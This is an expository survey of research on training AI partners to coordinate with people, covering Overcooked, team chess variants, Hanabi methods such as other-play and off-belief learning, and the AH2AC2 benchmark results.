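
To learn how good a position is when playing with a particular partner, a program needs games in which that partner makes some of the moves. Training takes far more games than a person could play, so researchers use a model of a person as the partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this in Overcooked and then tested the result with people. Hamade and colleagues later studied the same problem in chess, with a much larger skill gap between partners, but used only programs as partners.

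### Why a partner's mistake is worse than an opponent's

Carroll and colleagues compare two tiny games. In both, the program chooses left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive game, the program chooses as if the person will make whichever move leaves it the fewest points. It goes right, where it gets at least 3 points, and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program and the person share a score. The program goes left because the best outcome there is 8 points, but the person makes the other choice and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

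A program can safely assume that its opponent plays perfectly, since any mistake by the opponent helps the program. But if it assumes the same about a partner who then makes a mistake, it may get the worst possible result.

Teams of people and programs had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues point out that the programs' individual ability may explain those teams' success, in which case the results provide little evidence about coordination.

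### A cook trained with a model of people

Their version of Overcooked has only one dish, onion soup. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of it. There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

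The researchers collected games between pairs of people online and kept 12 to 17 for each kitchen. They split these into two groups and trained an imitation model on each, one to serve as the partner in training and the other as the human proxy in the final test. Both models sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

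The "human-aware" cook learned by reinforcement learning. It played with the training model, whose policy stayed fixed, and adjusted its own policy to raise the team's score. When it trained this way from the start, it tended to let its more competent partner do all the work and never learned to cook. In four of the five kitchens, training therefore started with self-play, where the cook's partner was a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the training model. Forced Coordination didn't need this, because the team can't score there if one cook is idle.

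Carroll and colleagues compared this cook with one trained by ordinary self-play and with one trained in a small population of programs that all played with one another. They also tested the imitation model itself as a teammate. They trained another cook with the test proxy to find out how much better a cook could do with perfect knowledge of its partner.

The self-play and population cooks did extremely well with partners of their own kind but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the imitation model. The human-aware cook did much better with the proxy and came closer to the cook that had trained with it. The remaining gap is unsurprising because the two human models had learned from different games. The proxy was also probably easier to predict than a person, because both models came from the same method and the same small pool of players.

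Watching the games suggested where the improvement came from. One kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, has two pots, and the self-play cook had learned to use only the top one. When a partner filled the bottom pot, the self-play cook stood waiting for someone to deliver a soup from the top one. The human-aware cook used both pots. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks must circle a counter, the self-play cook usually kept going in one direction, colliding with its partner until the partner gave way. The human-aware cook often followed the partner's choice of route when carrying onions, but held to the shorter path when taking a plate to a finished soup.

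A wrong model can be worse than none if a program relies on it too heavily. Carroll and colleagues also built planners, which calculate a sequence of steps in advance instead of learning a policy. A planner with an exact model of the proxy worked well with it, but one that used the training model to predict the proxy often got stuck with it in a loop for the rest of the game, partly because both always chose their most likely action. They tested the planners in only two kitchens because planning in the others took too much computing.

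### The same cooks with real people

To test the cooks with people, the researchers recruited 60 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant played in all five kitchens with just one of three cooks: self-play, population or human-aware.

In three kitchens, teams with the human-aware cook scored higher than teams with either alternative. In the other two, they scored about as high as teams with the better alternative. Over all five kitchens, they scored higher than teams with each alternative by a statistically significant margin. In some cases, a person and the human-aware cook also did significantly better than two people did together. An imitation model seldom beats the players it copies, so in those cases training the cook to respond well to people probably gave better results than training it to copy them would have.

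However, the advantage was smaller than with the proxy, and it depended partly on which games were counted. Many participants had spent their games getting in the program's way or just watching it, perhaps to see what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, either for this behavior or because the games were broken, with similar numbers for each of the three cooks. When they kept the uncooperative games in the analysis, the lead over the population cook remained significant, but the lead over the self-play cook narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). After the test with people, the researchers also improved the training settings but reran only the simulations, so the human and simulated results come from slightly different programs.

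One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play cook always carried a finished soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People, unlike the proxy, could learn to step aside. Such adaptation mostly helps inflexible programs, so the human-aware cook had less to gain from it. That cook had also never trained with a partner that learns, so it couldn't take advantage of one.

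The human-aware cook's performance also depended on how well the imitation model matched people. It did less well in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, where the match was poor.

The cook may instead have benefited only from its partner's unpredictability. An imitation model makes more random moves than a self-play program does, so training with it exposes a cook to more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because population training is also meant to provide variety but didn't solve the problem. However, their population had only three members, and they accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss without any human data.

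Researchers still use this version of Overcooked to test AI partners with people. In *CooT* (2025), participants played with seven programs in each of three kitchens.

### Chess with a weak teammate

In chess, the stronger partner can be so much better that the weaker one can't follow its plans at all, whereas two cooks differ more in habits than in skill. Hamade and colleagues studied this skill gap with two team games in which partners can't discuss their moves.

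In Stochastic Tag Team, a fair coin decides which partner makes each move, so the strong player can't count on finishing a plan itself. If a plan needs three more precise moves from the team, the chance that the weak partner will have to make at least one of them is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%.

In Hand and Brain, the strong player is the brain and only names the type of piece to move, so the weak player, the hand, makes every move. Naming "knight" may be a bad choice even if the best move is a knight move, because the hand might move the other knight.

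Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong player and partnered each with a weaker one, Maia 1100. The standard opposing team also had Maia 1100 as its weaker player, partnered with a small version of Leela.

*Tree* adds search to Maia 1100. Its policy steers the search mostly toward moves that players at the weak partner's level make, and its values estimate how such players would fare from each position. But as the search goes on, it concentrates on the best continuation found so far, so Tree's evaluations still assume somewhat better play than Maia 1100 will produce.

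*Expector* uses models of the other players to calculate the average result of a move over a short stretch of play. In Tag Team, the coin makes each player on a side equally likely to move next, so the probability that a side plays move a is

M(a) = ½ · strong(a) + ½ · weak(a)

where strong(a) and weak(a) are the probabilities that its two players would choose a. If the calculation runs as far as the opponents' reply b and the team's own next move c, the expected value of a move m is

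E(m) = Σ M_opponents(b) · M_own(c) · v(m, b, c), summed over all b and c

Here v(m, b, c) is the estimated chance of winning after those three moves, and each M depends on the position at that point. Expector plays the move with the highest expected value. An ordinary engine would instead assume that the opponents play their best b and its own side plays its best c. In Hand and Brain, Expector likewise averages over the moves the hand might make with each type of piece, then names the type with the best average.

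*Attuned* trains by reinforcement learning on the team game itself, in which weak players also take part, so its network can learn the effects of their mistakes without calculating them move by move. Of the three, it is the most similar to the human-aware cook.

All three types beat Leela's team, although each is weaker than Leela in ordinary chess. Expector's team had a win-share of 66.5% in Tag Team, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Alone against Leela, Expector scored 14%, a deficit of about 315 points. Tree is the player mentioned earlier that scored about 60% as a brain.

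Plain Maia didn't beat Leela's team when it played in the same seat, so the strong player needed both some ability of its own and information about how weak players move.

Playing strength matters less in these games than in ordinary chess because Maia 1100 makes so many of the moves. If it regularly loses pieces or misses chances to capture them, a strong partner gains more by changing how often it makes these mistakes than by finding slightly better moves of its own.

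Expector had an accurate model of the weak players because they were Maia 1100, an advantage no program would have with a person. The planner in Overcooked also did well with an exact model of its partner and badly with an approximate one. Expector is less likely to fail so completely, because it averages over many possible moves instead of relying on one prediction. Even so, 66.5% is best read as the result with near-perfect knowledge of the partner.

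### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

Leela's team also includes a weak player, and a strong player can gain by making that player's task harder, which Hamade and colleagues call tricking. They call it helping when the strong player's move improves its own partner's next move, and they classify effects that appear later in the game as indirect.

A trap shows how tricking enters Expector's calculation. Suppose a quiet move gives a 55% chance of winning whatever the reply. A trap gives 48% against the right reply and 90% against the wrong one. The strong opponent never falls for it, while the weak one does half the time. Since the coin picks the weak opponent half the time, the trap works in a quarter of cases:

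0.75 × 48% + 0.25 × 90% = 58.5%

Expector sets the trap, while Leela plays the quiet move. The trap is the better choice in this game, but Expector's choice has nothing to do with its own partner. Against Leela alone, the same trap would lower Expector's chances from 55% to 48%.

In Tag Team, all three agents gained partly by inducing mistakes by the opposing weak player. Hamade and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the next moves of Attuned's partner compared with those it would have made after Leela's moves, so Attuned's advantage must have come from inducing mistakes and from effects that took longer to appear.

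The researchers also compared strong players that could use only one of the two effects. Tricking alone gave a win-share of 62.5% and helping alone gave 57.0%, where 50% is even. A program designed to help its partner can therefore raise its team's win-share, but a high win-share may come mainly from the program's effect on the opposing team.

Whether it matters that a program gains partly by tricking opponents, and not only by helping its partner, depends on the use. A club player who gets advice during a game against another club player will welcome moves that are hard to answer, and good human players choose such moves deliberately. Against an opponent that rarely errs, tricks would stop working and the program could only contribute by helping its partner. Confusing opponents also doesn't help a program teach or be understood, if that is its purpose.

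### Can a partner's follow-up show that a move is interpretable?

Hamade and colleagues propose that a move is interpretable if and only if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This principle lets researchers score interpretability instead of asking vaguely whether a move is understood, but the experiments only partly support it.

A team's win-share is the wrong score for this purpose because it includes tricking. Attuned is the more compatible partner by results, since its team beats Leela's, but its partner's next moves are no better than they would be with Leela. Judged by the principle itself, Attuned's moves therefore show no sign of being easier to interpret. The 57.0% from helping alone is much better evidence that some moves are easier for a weak player to follow up.

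Even a clean measure of how much the strong player helps would not show whether its partner understands its moves. If the strong player wins the enemy queen through a deep combination, its partner may then win with almost any sensible moves, without understanding the combination. In hand-and-brain chess, where the brain names a piece and the hand chooses its move, the brain can help by naming a piece that has only one legal move. In both cases the partner plays well because its task is easy.

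A move can also be intelligible to a player and still be a bad choice for them. A coach may show a pupil a sacrifice and explain that it exposes the enemy king. The pupil may fully understand the explanation but then fail to find the four accurate moves needed to finish the attack.

These objections are much weaker if the principle is taken as a definition for designing teammates. A designer mainly needs to know whether the partner can carry on, and experiments with Maia 1100 can test that. But Maia 1100 only predicts the next move from the position, so the experiments can't show whether the moves are intelligible to people.

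### Other levels and other styles

Hamade and colleagues also tried weak partners modelled on 23 individual players, because a strong player built around Maia 1100 would be of little use if it worked only with that partner. The median win-share against Leela's team was 53.3%, a small advantage of about 23 Elo points, and the result was significantly above 50% with 18 of the 23 partners.

The method failed with a partner as strong as the original but with a different style of play. A low rating is evidently not enough to predict how a partner will respond. Two players may lose equally often while one overlooks attacks on its pieces and the other mishandles endgames. A move that protects one from its usual mistakes may not help the other.

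The method may still work with people despite this failure. Maia makes many of the same mistakes as the players it learned from, and human players of similar strength probably have more in common with one another than with an arbitrary weak program. The models of individual players are closer to real people, and the results mostly held for them. But each is still an imitation, and the style test shows how much the results can depend on details that an imitation gets wrong.

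### Knowing the team or knowing chess

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) uses a different design, which makes it easier to see how much it helps to know about the partners. The work was inspired by "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, which teams of a person and a chess program consistently won. Players on these teams said it helped to know when to trust the program and when to trust themselves.

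The simulated team consists of Maia 1900 and a version of Leela of nearly equal strength, both playing without search. Whenever they choose different moves, a manager decides which one to play. The opponent is a version of Stockfish that searches one move ahead.

One manager is a stronger version of Stockfish that compares the two suggestions. Another is a network trained on the results of games the team finished from positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, with one game for each suggested move. Its input is only the position, not the two suggested moves. A third, the "oracle", plays out both suggestions using exact information about how the team and the opponent will continue.

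| Player or manager | Win-share over 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Stockfish as manager, searching to depth 1 | 47.8% |
| Stockfish as manager, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Network trained on the team's results | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

Every manager in the table produced synergy, since the team did better than Maia alone. Searching deeper barely improved Stockfish as a manager, although it made it a much better player. At depth 15, it would have scored 94.2% if it had chosen its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a manager this strong doesn't properly allow for what its weaker teammates will do next. It evaluates positions as if it will play the rest of the game itself, which is the same error that makes an engine a poor partner.

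The trained manager had less chess knowledge but had learned from what this team did with its positions. It also learned something about the game itself, such as to pay more attention to pieces under attack. The oracle's result suggests that much better choices exist, although part of its lead may come from access to the opponent's replies, a form of tricking that no manager could fully use in a real game.

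The benefit shrank as Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. With a moderate gap between the teammates, the trained manager still produced synergy, but less than Stockfish did. With larger gaps, neither produced any. The oracle still found moments when the weaker player's suggestion was better, but they were apparently rare and hard to recognise. This limit matters for superhuman partners because a person would be much further behind a modern engine than Maia was behind any of these versions of Leela.

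### Later tests with people

Hamade and colleagues left tests with human partners to future work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) later paired 21 club players with Maia, at a rating of 1500, to play Hand and Brain. Maia was a human-like partner, not a strong one trained to suit the players.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) used Cicero, a strong Diplomacy program, to suggest orders and messages to players based on what each player intended to do. In a dozen games, both novices and experienced players benefited from some of the advice. It helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes surpass them, and reading it could help even players who didn't follow it. A dozen games is a small sample, and Cicero hadn't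 been trained to make up for a novice's mistakes. But its advice still helped, which suggests that a strong program can be useful without such training if the person is free to ignore it.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in chess. Its assistant occasionally replaces a player's move with the one that has the best expected result if that player continues the game. This is roughly what Expector does for Maia 1100, but for a human player.

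Let V(s) be the player's expected result from position s, and Q(s, a) the expected result if the assistant plays move a there and the player makes all the later moves. The benefit of stepping in is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the assistant may step in only once in a game, it should play the move with the highest Q, at the point where that move's Δ is largest. Suppose the assistant's best move would raise a player's expected score from 50% to 53% in the opening, and from 45% to 60% in the middlegame, where the player is about to miss something. The assistant should save its one intervention for the middlegame. During a real game, later opportunities are uncertain, so the assistant has to weigh a benefit now against the chance of a larger one.

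With several interventions, the calculation is no longer exact, because Q assumes that the person will play the rest of the game alone. Narayanan and colleagues use it anyway because it should be nearly right when interventions are rare. In their simulations, the method still did better than the alternatives when the assistant could play as many as half of the moves.

The estimates come from a Leela network that the researchers trained further on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input. The ratings range from 400 to 2800, so one model can estimate what a position is worth to a beginner and to a master. It learned the values from the results of games between people, in which both sides make mistakes. A move can therefore have a high value because it is easy to follow up or because opponents tend to answer it badly. The value alone doesn't distinguish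 between these two reasons.

In simulated games where the assistant could step in only a few times, these interventions did better than Stockfish's moves at every skill level. Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games in total. Each person played under the different conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences between players. The interventions significantly improved the results of low- and medium-skill players. For highly skilled players, the interventions did about as well as Stockfish's moves.

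This pattern fits the reasoning behind the method. Better players more often find the continuation Stockfish calculated, so there is less to gain from choosing an easier move. Twenty players are too few to show at what rating the advantage disappears.

The result is good evidence that values adjusted for human mistakes can help real people, which the chess experiments with Maia could only suggest. It doesn't show that a program must make this adjustment to be useful. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues improved performance in Overcooked by choosing interventions where people's actions fell furthest short of an optimal player's, without accounting for how people would play afterwards. The result also doesn't test a lasting partnership, because the assistant took over single moves and didn't have to develop a shared way of playing, as a partner in Overcooked or Hanabi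 must.

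## Learning to cooperate without private conventions

Researchers need records of human play to train an AI partner with a model of people, but few cooperative tasks have many such records. Some researchers therefore train a program from the rules of the game alone and try to stop it from developing conventions that nobody else knows. If they succeed, a human stranger should find the program easier to play with.

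### Other-play

In the ten-lever game, two self-play programs usually fail when paired because each has settled by chance on one of nine identical levers. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a form of training in which settling on one of these levers brings no benefit. It uses the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and scores unchanged. Any reordering of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, so the game has 9! = 362,880 symmetries. None of them moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever is worth the same number of points.

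Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) itself. Other-play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling. The program therefore trains with partners who use its own strategy but may have attached it to different levers.

Suppose the program pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the other nine the rest of the time. However it chooses among the nine, the random relabelling makes its partner equally likely to pull each of them. When both players pull a 1-point lever, they match one time in nine, so the expected score is

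0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9

This comes to 0.11 for q = 0, 0.25 for q = ½ and 0.90 for q = 1. The curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end, and other-play selects the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer who can't communicate with the first has no better training method. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels the designers could use to coordinate. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same answer by building the symmetry into the network, which has to treat the nine levers alike.

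In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable but the numbers aren't, since cards must be played in numerical order. During training, each player sees the colours randomly relabelled, so a hint that one player gives as red may reach the other as green. A rule such as "red means discard your first card" then fails, so the programs don't learn it.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
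|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with a prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the prediction task, the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. On its own, the task improved cross-play slightly more than other-play did, probably because it encourages programs to act on the information they have about the cards. Combining the task with other-play improved cross-play the most.

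Other-play can't remove private conventions that stay the same when the colours are swapped. For example, one of the other-play programs used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

In the test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The share of games that ended early because of too many mistakes fell from 85% to 45%. Hu and colleagues used each shuffled deck once with each program, and the other-play program scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The lead is large for such a small test, but some of it may come from other differences in training, because the self-play program came from an earlier project.

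Other-play also has no way to choose between solutions that score equally well. Suppose two players try to pull the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds, and they happen to match in the first. They'll match again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, so separately trained programs may learn different rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that other-play falls short in a two-stage lever game unless every training run settles on the same class of solution, and proposes a tie-breaking rule.

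Researchers in zero-shot coordination imagine independent teams that agree on a training method and then each write their own version. Most test this by running a single version from different random starts. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this shortcut misleads. They built 22 versions of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 that played well enough. Programs averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the differences in code hardly mattered. However, one team wrote all the versions, and a human partner hasn't agreed to any training method.

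### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, a player can learn from a hint that a card is green. If the partners have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is playable, the player also learns that the card can be played. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method that controls how much players infer from each other's actions in this way.

The method uses a fixed policy, π₀, to interpret the past and learns a new policy, π₁, for the future. The value of an action is

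Q(a) = the expected score if the player takes action a now and everyone follows π₁ afterwards, with the hidden cards as likely as they would be if π₀ had chosen all past actions

The program then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a small number, so it nearly always takes the best one. If π₀ chooses at random, a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. A player can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal information.

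Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can guess, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game and gain half a point.

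In self-play, the players learn to use the light as a code and score 10. Separately trained players choose opposite codes about half the time, and then they lose 10. Off-belief learning with a random π₀ avoids the code. Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes the half point instead. If he can see the pet, he guesses correctly. Alice therefore expects half a point from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. This works just as well when the players are trained separately.

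It matters that Alice expects Bob to act sensibly in future. An older approach trains her to respond to a Bob who acts at random. That Bob may guess wrong even after seeing the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point.

In games where players take turns, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and T. On the last turn, π₀ determines what the earlier actions mean, so every action has a definite value. Those values determine the last player's move, which in turn fixes the values of actions on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Self-play lacks this fixed starting point because the meaning of a hint depends on a partner who is still learning.

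Hanabi has too many possible situations to work through in this way, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to sample hands the player might hold if π₀ had chosen the past actions. On each turn during training, they simulated the player's action in a game with such a hand, had the partner reply using π₁, and trained on the result.

The researchers also applied the method in levels. Level 1 uses a random π₀ and reads hints more or less literally. Each later level uses the previous one as its π₀. Level 2 therefore assumes that past actions came from a sensible player who shares useful facts. If its partner passes up an action that looks good, it can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it.

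The first three columns of scores below come from Hu and colleagues. The last three come from Fukushima and colleagues, who measured the convention gap for programs playing with their own copies. The convention gap compares the failures expected from the literal hints with the actual failures. Hu and colleagues released Level 5 but did not publish results for it.

| Program | Score with its copy | Cross-play score | Score with a clone of human players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
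|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | – | – | – |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Level 5 | – | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 out of 25 with hardly any conventions. Both the colour and number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. Higher levels played cards that looked much riskier based on the literal information alone, but their plays failed less often than level 1's, so their partners' hints evidently conveyed more than their literal content. The programs learned to hint this way without being shown human games.

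Level 5's gap is close to the 26.2 points of human pairs, but each program was playing with a copy of itself, so this doesn't show that level 5 uses the same conventions as people. When level 1 played with level 5, level 1's overall gap was close to zero, but its gap on cards that no hint had touched was −19.5 points. Like the people who misjudged such cards when playing with programs, level 1 probably didn't allow for a partner leaving unplayable cards unhinted.

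Scores with the human clone rose by 2.5 points from level 1 to level 2 but by only 0.7 over the next two levels. Higher levels also suited some partners better than others. With a program that mainly uses colour hints, the average score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With one that mainly uses number hints, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. The higher levels probably favour colour conventions, which would help only with partners who interpret colour hints in a similar way.

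High cross-play scores don't require a special method. In *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025), Forkel and Foerster set a new record for cross-play between training runs using a standard learning method with a slightly larger bonus for keeping choices random. But a high cross-play score is weak evidence that a program will play well with people, since other-play scores nearly 22 in cross-play but less than 9 with the human clone.

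### Practising with many partners

An alternative to preventing conventions is to let many programs develop different ones and train a new program to cope with all of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues did this in Overcooked and called the method fictitious co-play (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021).

The researchers trained 32 cooks by self-play, varying only the random start, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. Different starts lead to different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners. They then froze all 96 versions and trained one new cook to score well with them. Since these partners no longer learn, the new cook has to adapt to them.

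With a human proxy, the new cook's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the cook had also trained with earlier versions of its partners, but only 4.7 when it had trained with fully trained partners alone. A cook that has trained only with experts may have no useful response to someone who stands still or goes the wrong way. Adding more partners also helped, though there was little gain beyond 32. Starting with 4 self-play cooks gave 8.4 deliveries, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8.

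Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with cooks from every training method in random order. Teams with the fictitious co-play cook delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other cook, including a human-aware cook of the kind Carroll and colleagues had developed. People also preferred it as a partner, though the preference over the human-aware cook was barely significant (p = 0.047), and in two kitchens some people preferred other cooks.

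The cook's behavior helps to explain these results. In most kitchens it moved more than the other cooks did, which suggests that it was blocked less often. Where there were two pots, it used both about equally, as people do, while the other cooks strongly preferred one. A participant said that some partners knew to go around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck'" until the person moved.

The human-aware cook might have narrowed the gap if its model of people had been built from more data, since it came from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The result still shows that people can do well with a cook trained without any human data, at least in a small kitchen where its partner's movements are visible.

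Random starts don't produce every habit a person might have. All the self-play cooks learn to maximise the same score, so training doesn't encourage habits that lower it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so the self-play cooks make only onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play cook spoils it. To prepare it for such a person, the training population needs to include cooks that prefer tomatoes even though this lowers the score.

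*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that rewards new cooks for doing badly with the cooks already in the population, so that each one learns a different convention. This could teach a cook to recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, so CoMeDi also mixes the partners during training to discourage this. In a test with people, only the CoMeDi cook surpassed the average of 3.25 that participants reached with an expert human partner, by a narrowly significant margin (p = 0.045). The test also showed that people use several conventions. The convention that ordinary self-play found worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

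*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) proposed a harsher test for Hanabi programs than cross-play between programs trained by the same method. It paired programs with partners trained by entirely different methods, and both other-play and off-belief learning did worse than they had in earlier tests. The Any-Play method, which adds rewards for varied behaviour to self-play, set a new record in this test. The test is closer to playing with people, who haven't trained by any of these methods, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the work was done, confirms that it didn't include people. Allen expects Any-Play to work with them because a similar approach succeeded in Overcooked.

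Recent work on Overcooked varies the kitchens as well as the partners, because a cook trained in only one kitchen may depend on its layout. The 2025 test with 20 people described earlier examined this kind of training. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a model on simulated cooks and uses it to generate new partners. A small amount of human data can make those partners more humanlike.

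### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Fictitious co-play and off-belief learning were developed in different games, which makes them hard to compare. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) compares both, and several other methods, in Hanabi with the same human proxies.

The organisers built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They first trained clones by imitation. Then they let each clone improve through self-play while penalising departures from the original, by minimising

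(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · KL(clone‖proxy)

This resembles the penalty described earlier for keeping strong play close to human play, and it made the proxies much more reliable. In two-player games with copies of themselves, the original clones made so many mistakes that they scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, compared with about 0.1% for the proxies.

Besides pairing the proxies with the clones, the organisers checked how well the proxies predicted human moves. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves in games they hadn't seen, 3 and 8 percentage points fewer than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. The organisers haven't tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate check.

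Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, about 2% of the full collection. They register in advance and connect their program to the organisers' server for a single run of 1,000 games. Because they can't download the proxies and get only one run, it is hard to tune a program to the proxies' quirks. A third mistake in a game reduces its score to zero.

| Program | Two players: average | Two players: median | Three players: average |
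|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| Best response to a clone, small dataset | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions described | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone, small dataset | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
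| Best response to a clone, full dataset | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning did best in two-player games under the contest's limits, without using any human games. The organisers had no three-player version of it to test. Second place went to an agent trained to play well with a clone of human players, much like Carroll and colleagues' human-aware cook. When trained on the full dataset, which entrants don't receive, this kind of agent scored about a point and a half higher than off-belief learning, so human data helps, but current methods need a lot of it.

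Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than its Overcooked results would suggest, although it trained with 36 self-play partners and four saved versions of each. An Overcooked player can see where its partner is going, and there are few routes to choose from, whereas a Hanabi player has to work out what a hint means, and 36 partners can develop only a small part of the possible codes. The organisers trained the fictitious co-play program only once, so another run might score somewhat differently.

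DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from 2025, had no special training in Hanabi. Giving it a written description of the human conventions nearly doubled its average score in two-player games, but at least half of those games still ended with a score of zero. In three-player games, it outscored every other program that kept to the contest's limits, and the description made little difference. Each average comes from only 100 games, and newer models may do better.

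Off-belief learning's score of 21.04 is also much higher than the 16.76 that level 4 scored with the human clone in 2021. The AH2AC2 proxies are less likely than the clone to ruin a game by blundering, and the two sets of human games came from different websites. Either difference could explain much of the improvement, so neither score is a reliable estimate of how the program would do with a person.

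### Conventions that come from history

A basic objection to training without human data is that many human conventions come from past events, so a program cannot discover them by reasoning about a game's symmetries. Suppose that people who play the lever game all pull the leftmost 1-point lever. Other-play would choose the 0.9-point lever and score nothing with them. A program that pulled a lever at random would match them one time in ten, and one that had watched a single game could match them every time.

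The objection is correct about conventions of this kind. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a matrix game in which no solution stands out and success depends on both players sharing an arbitrary convention. Methods that avoid such conventions don't help there.

Some conventions are not arbitrary. A player who wants a card played has a reason to point it out, and a partner who understands this has a reason to play it. Off-belief learning can derive this convention at level 2 from the level 1 policy, and people may have arrived at similar rules for the same reason. This would explain how a program that had never seen a human game could score 21 with proxies trained on a community's conventions.

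If so, the best response trained on the full dataset suggests that history adds roughly 1.5 points out of 25. That figure could be too low, because the proxies are imperfect copies of people. If they don't reproduce a convention that people use, such as the finesse described earlier, a program loses no points in this test for not knowing it. With a real player who tries a finesse, the program might play the wrong card or miss the signal.

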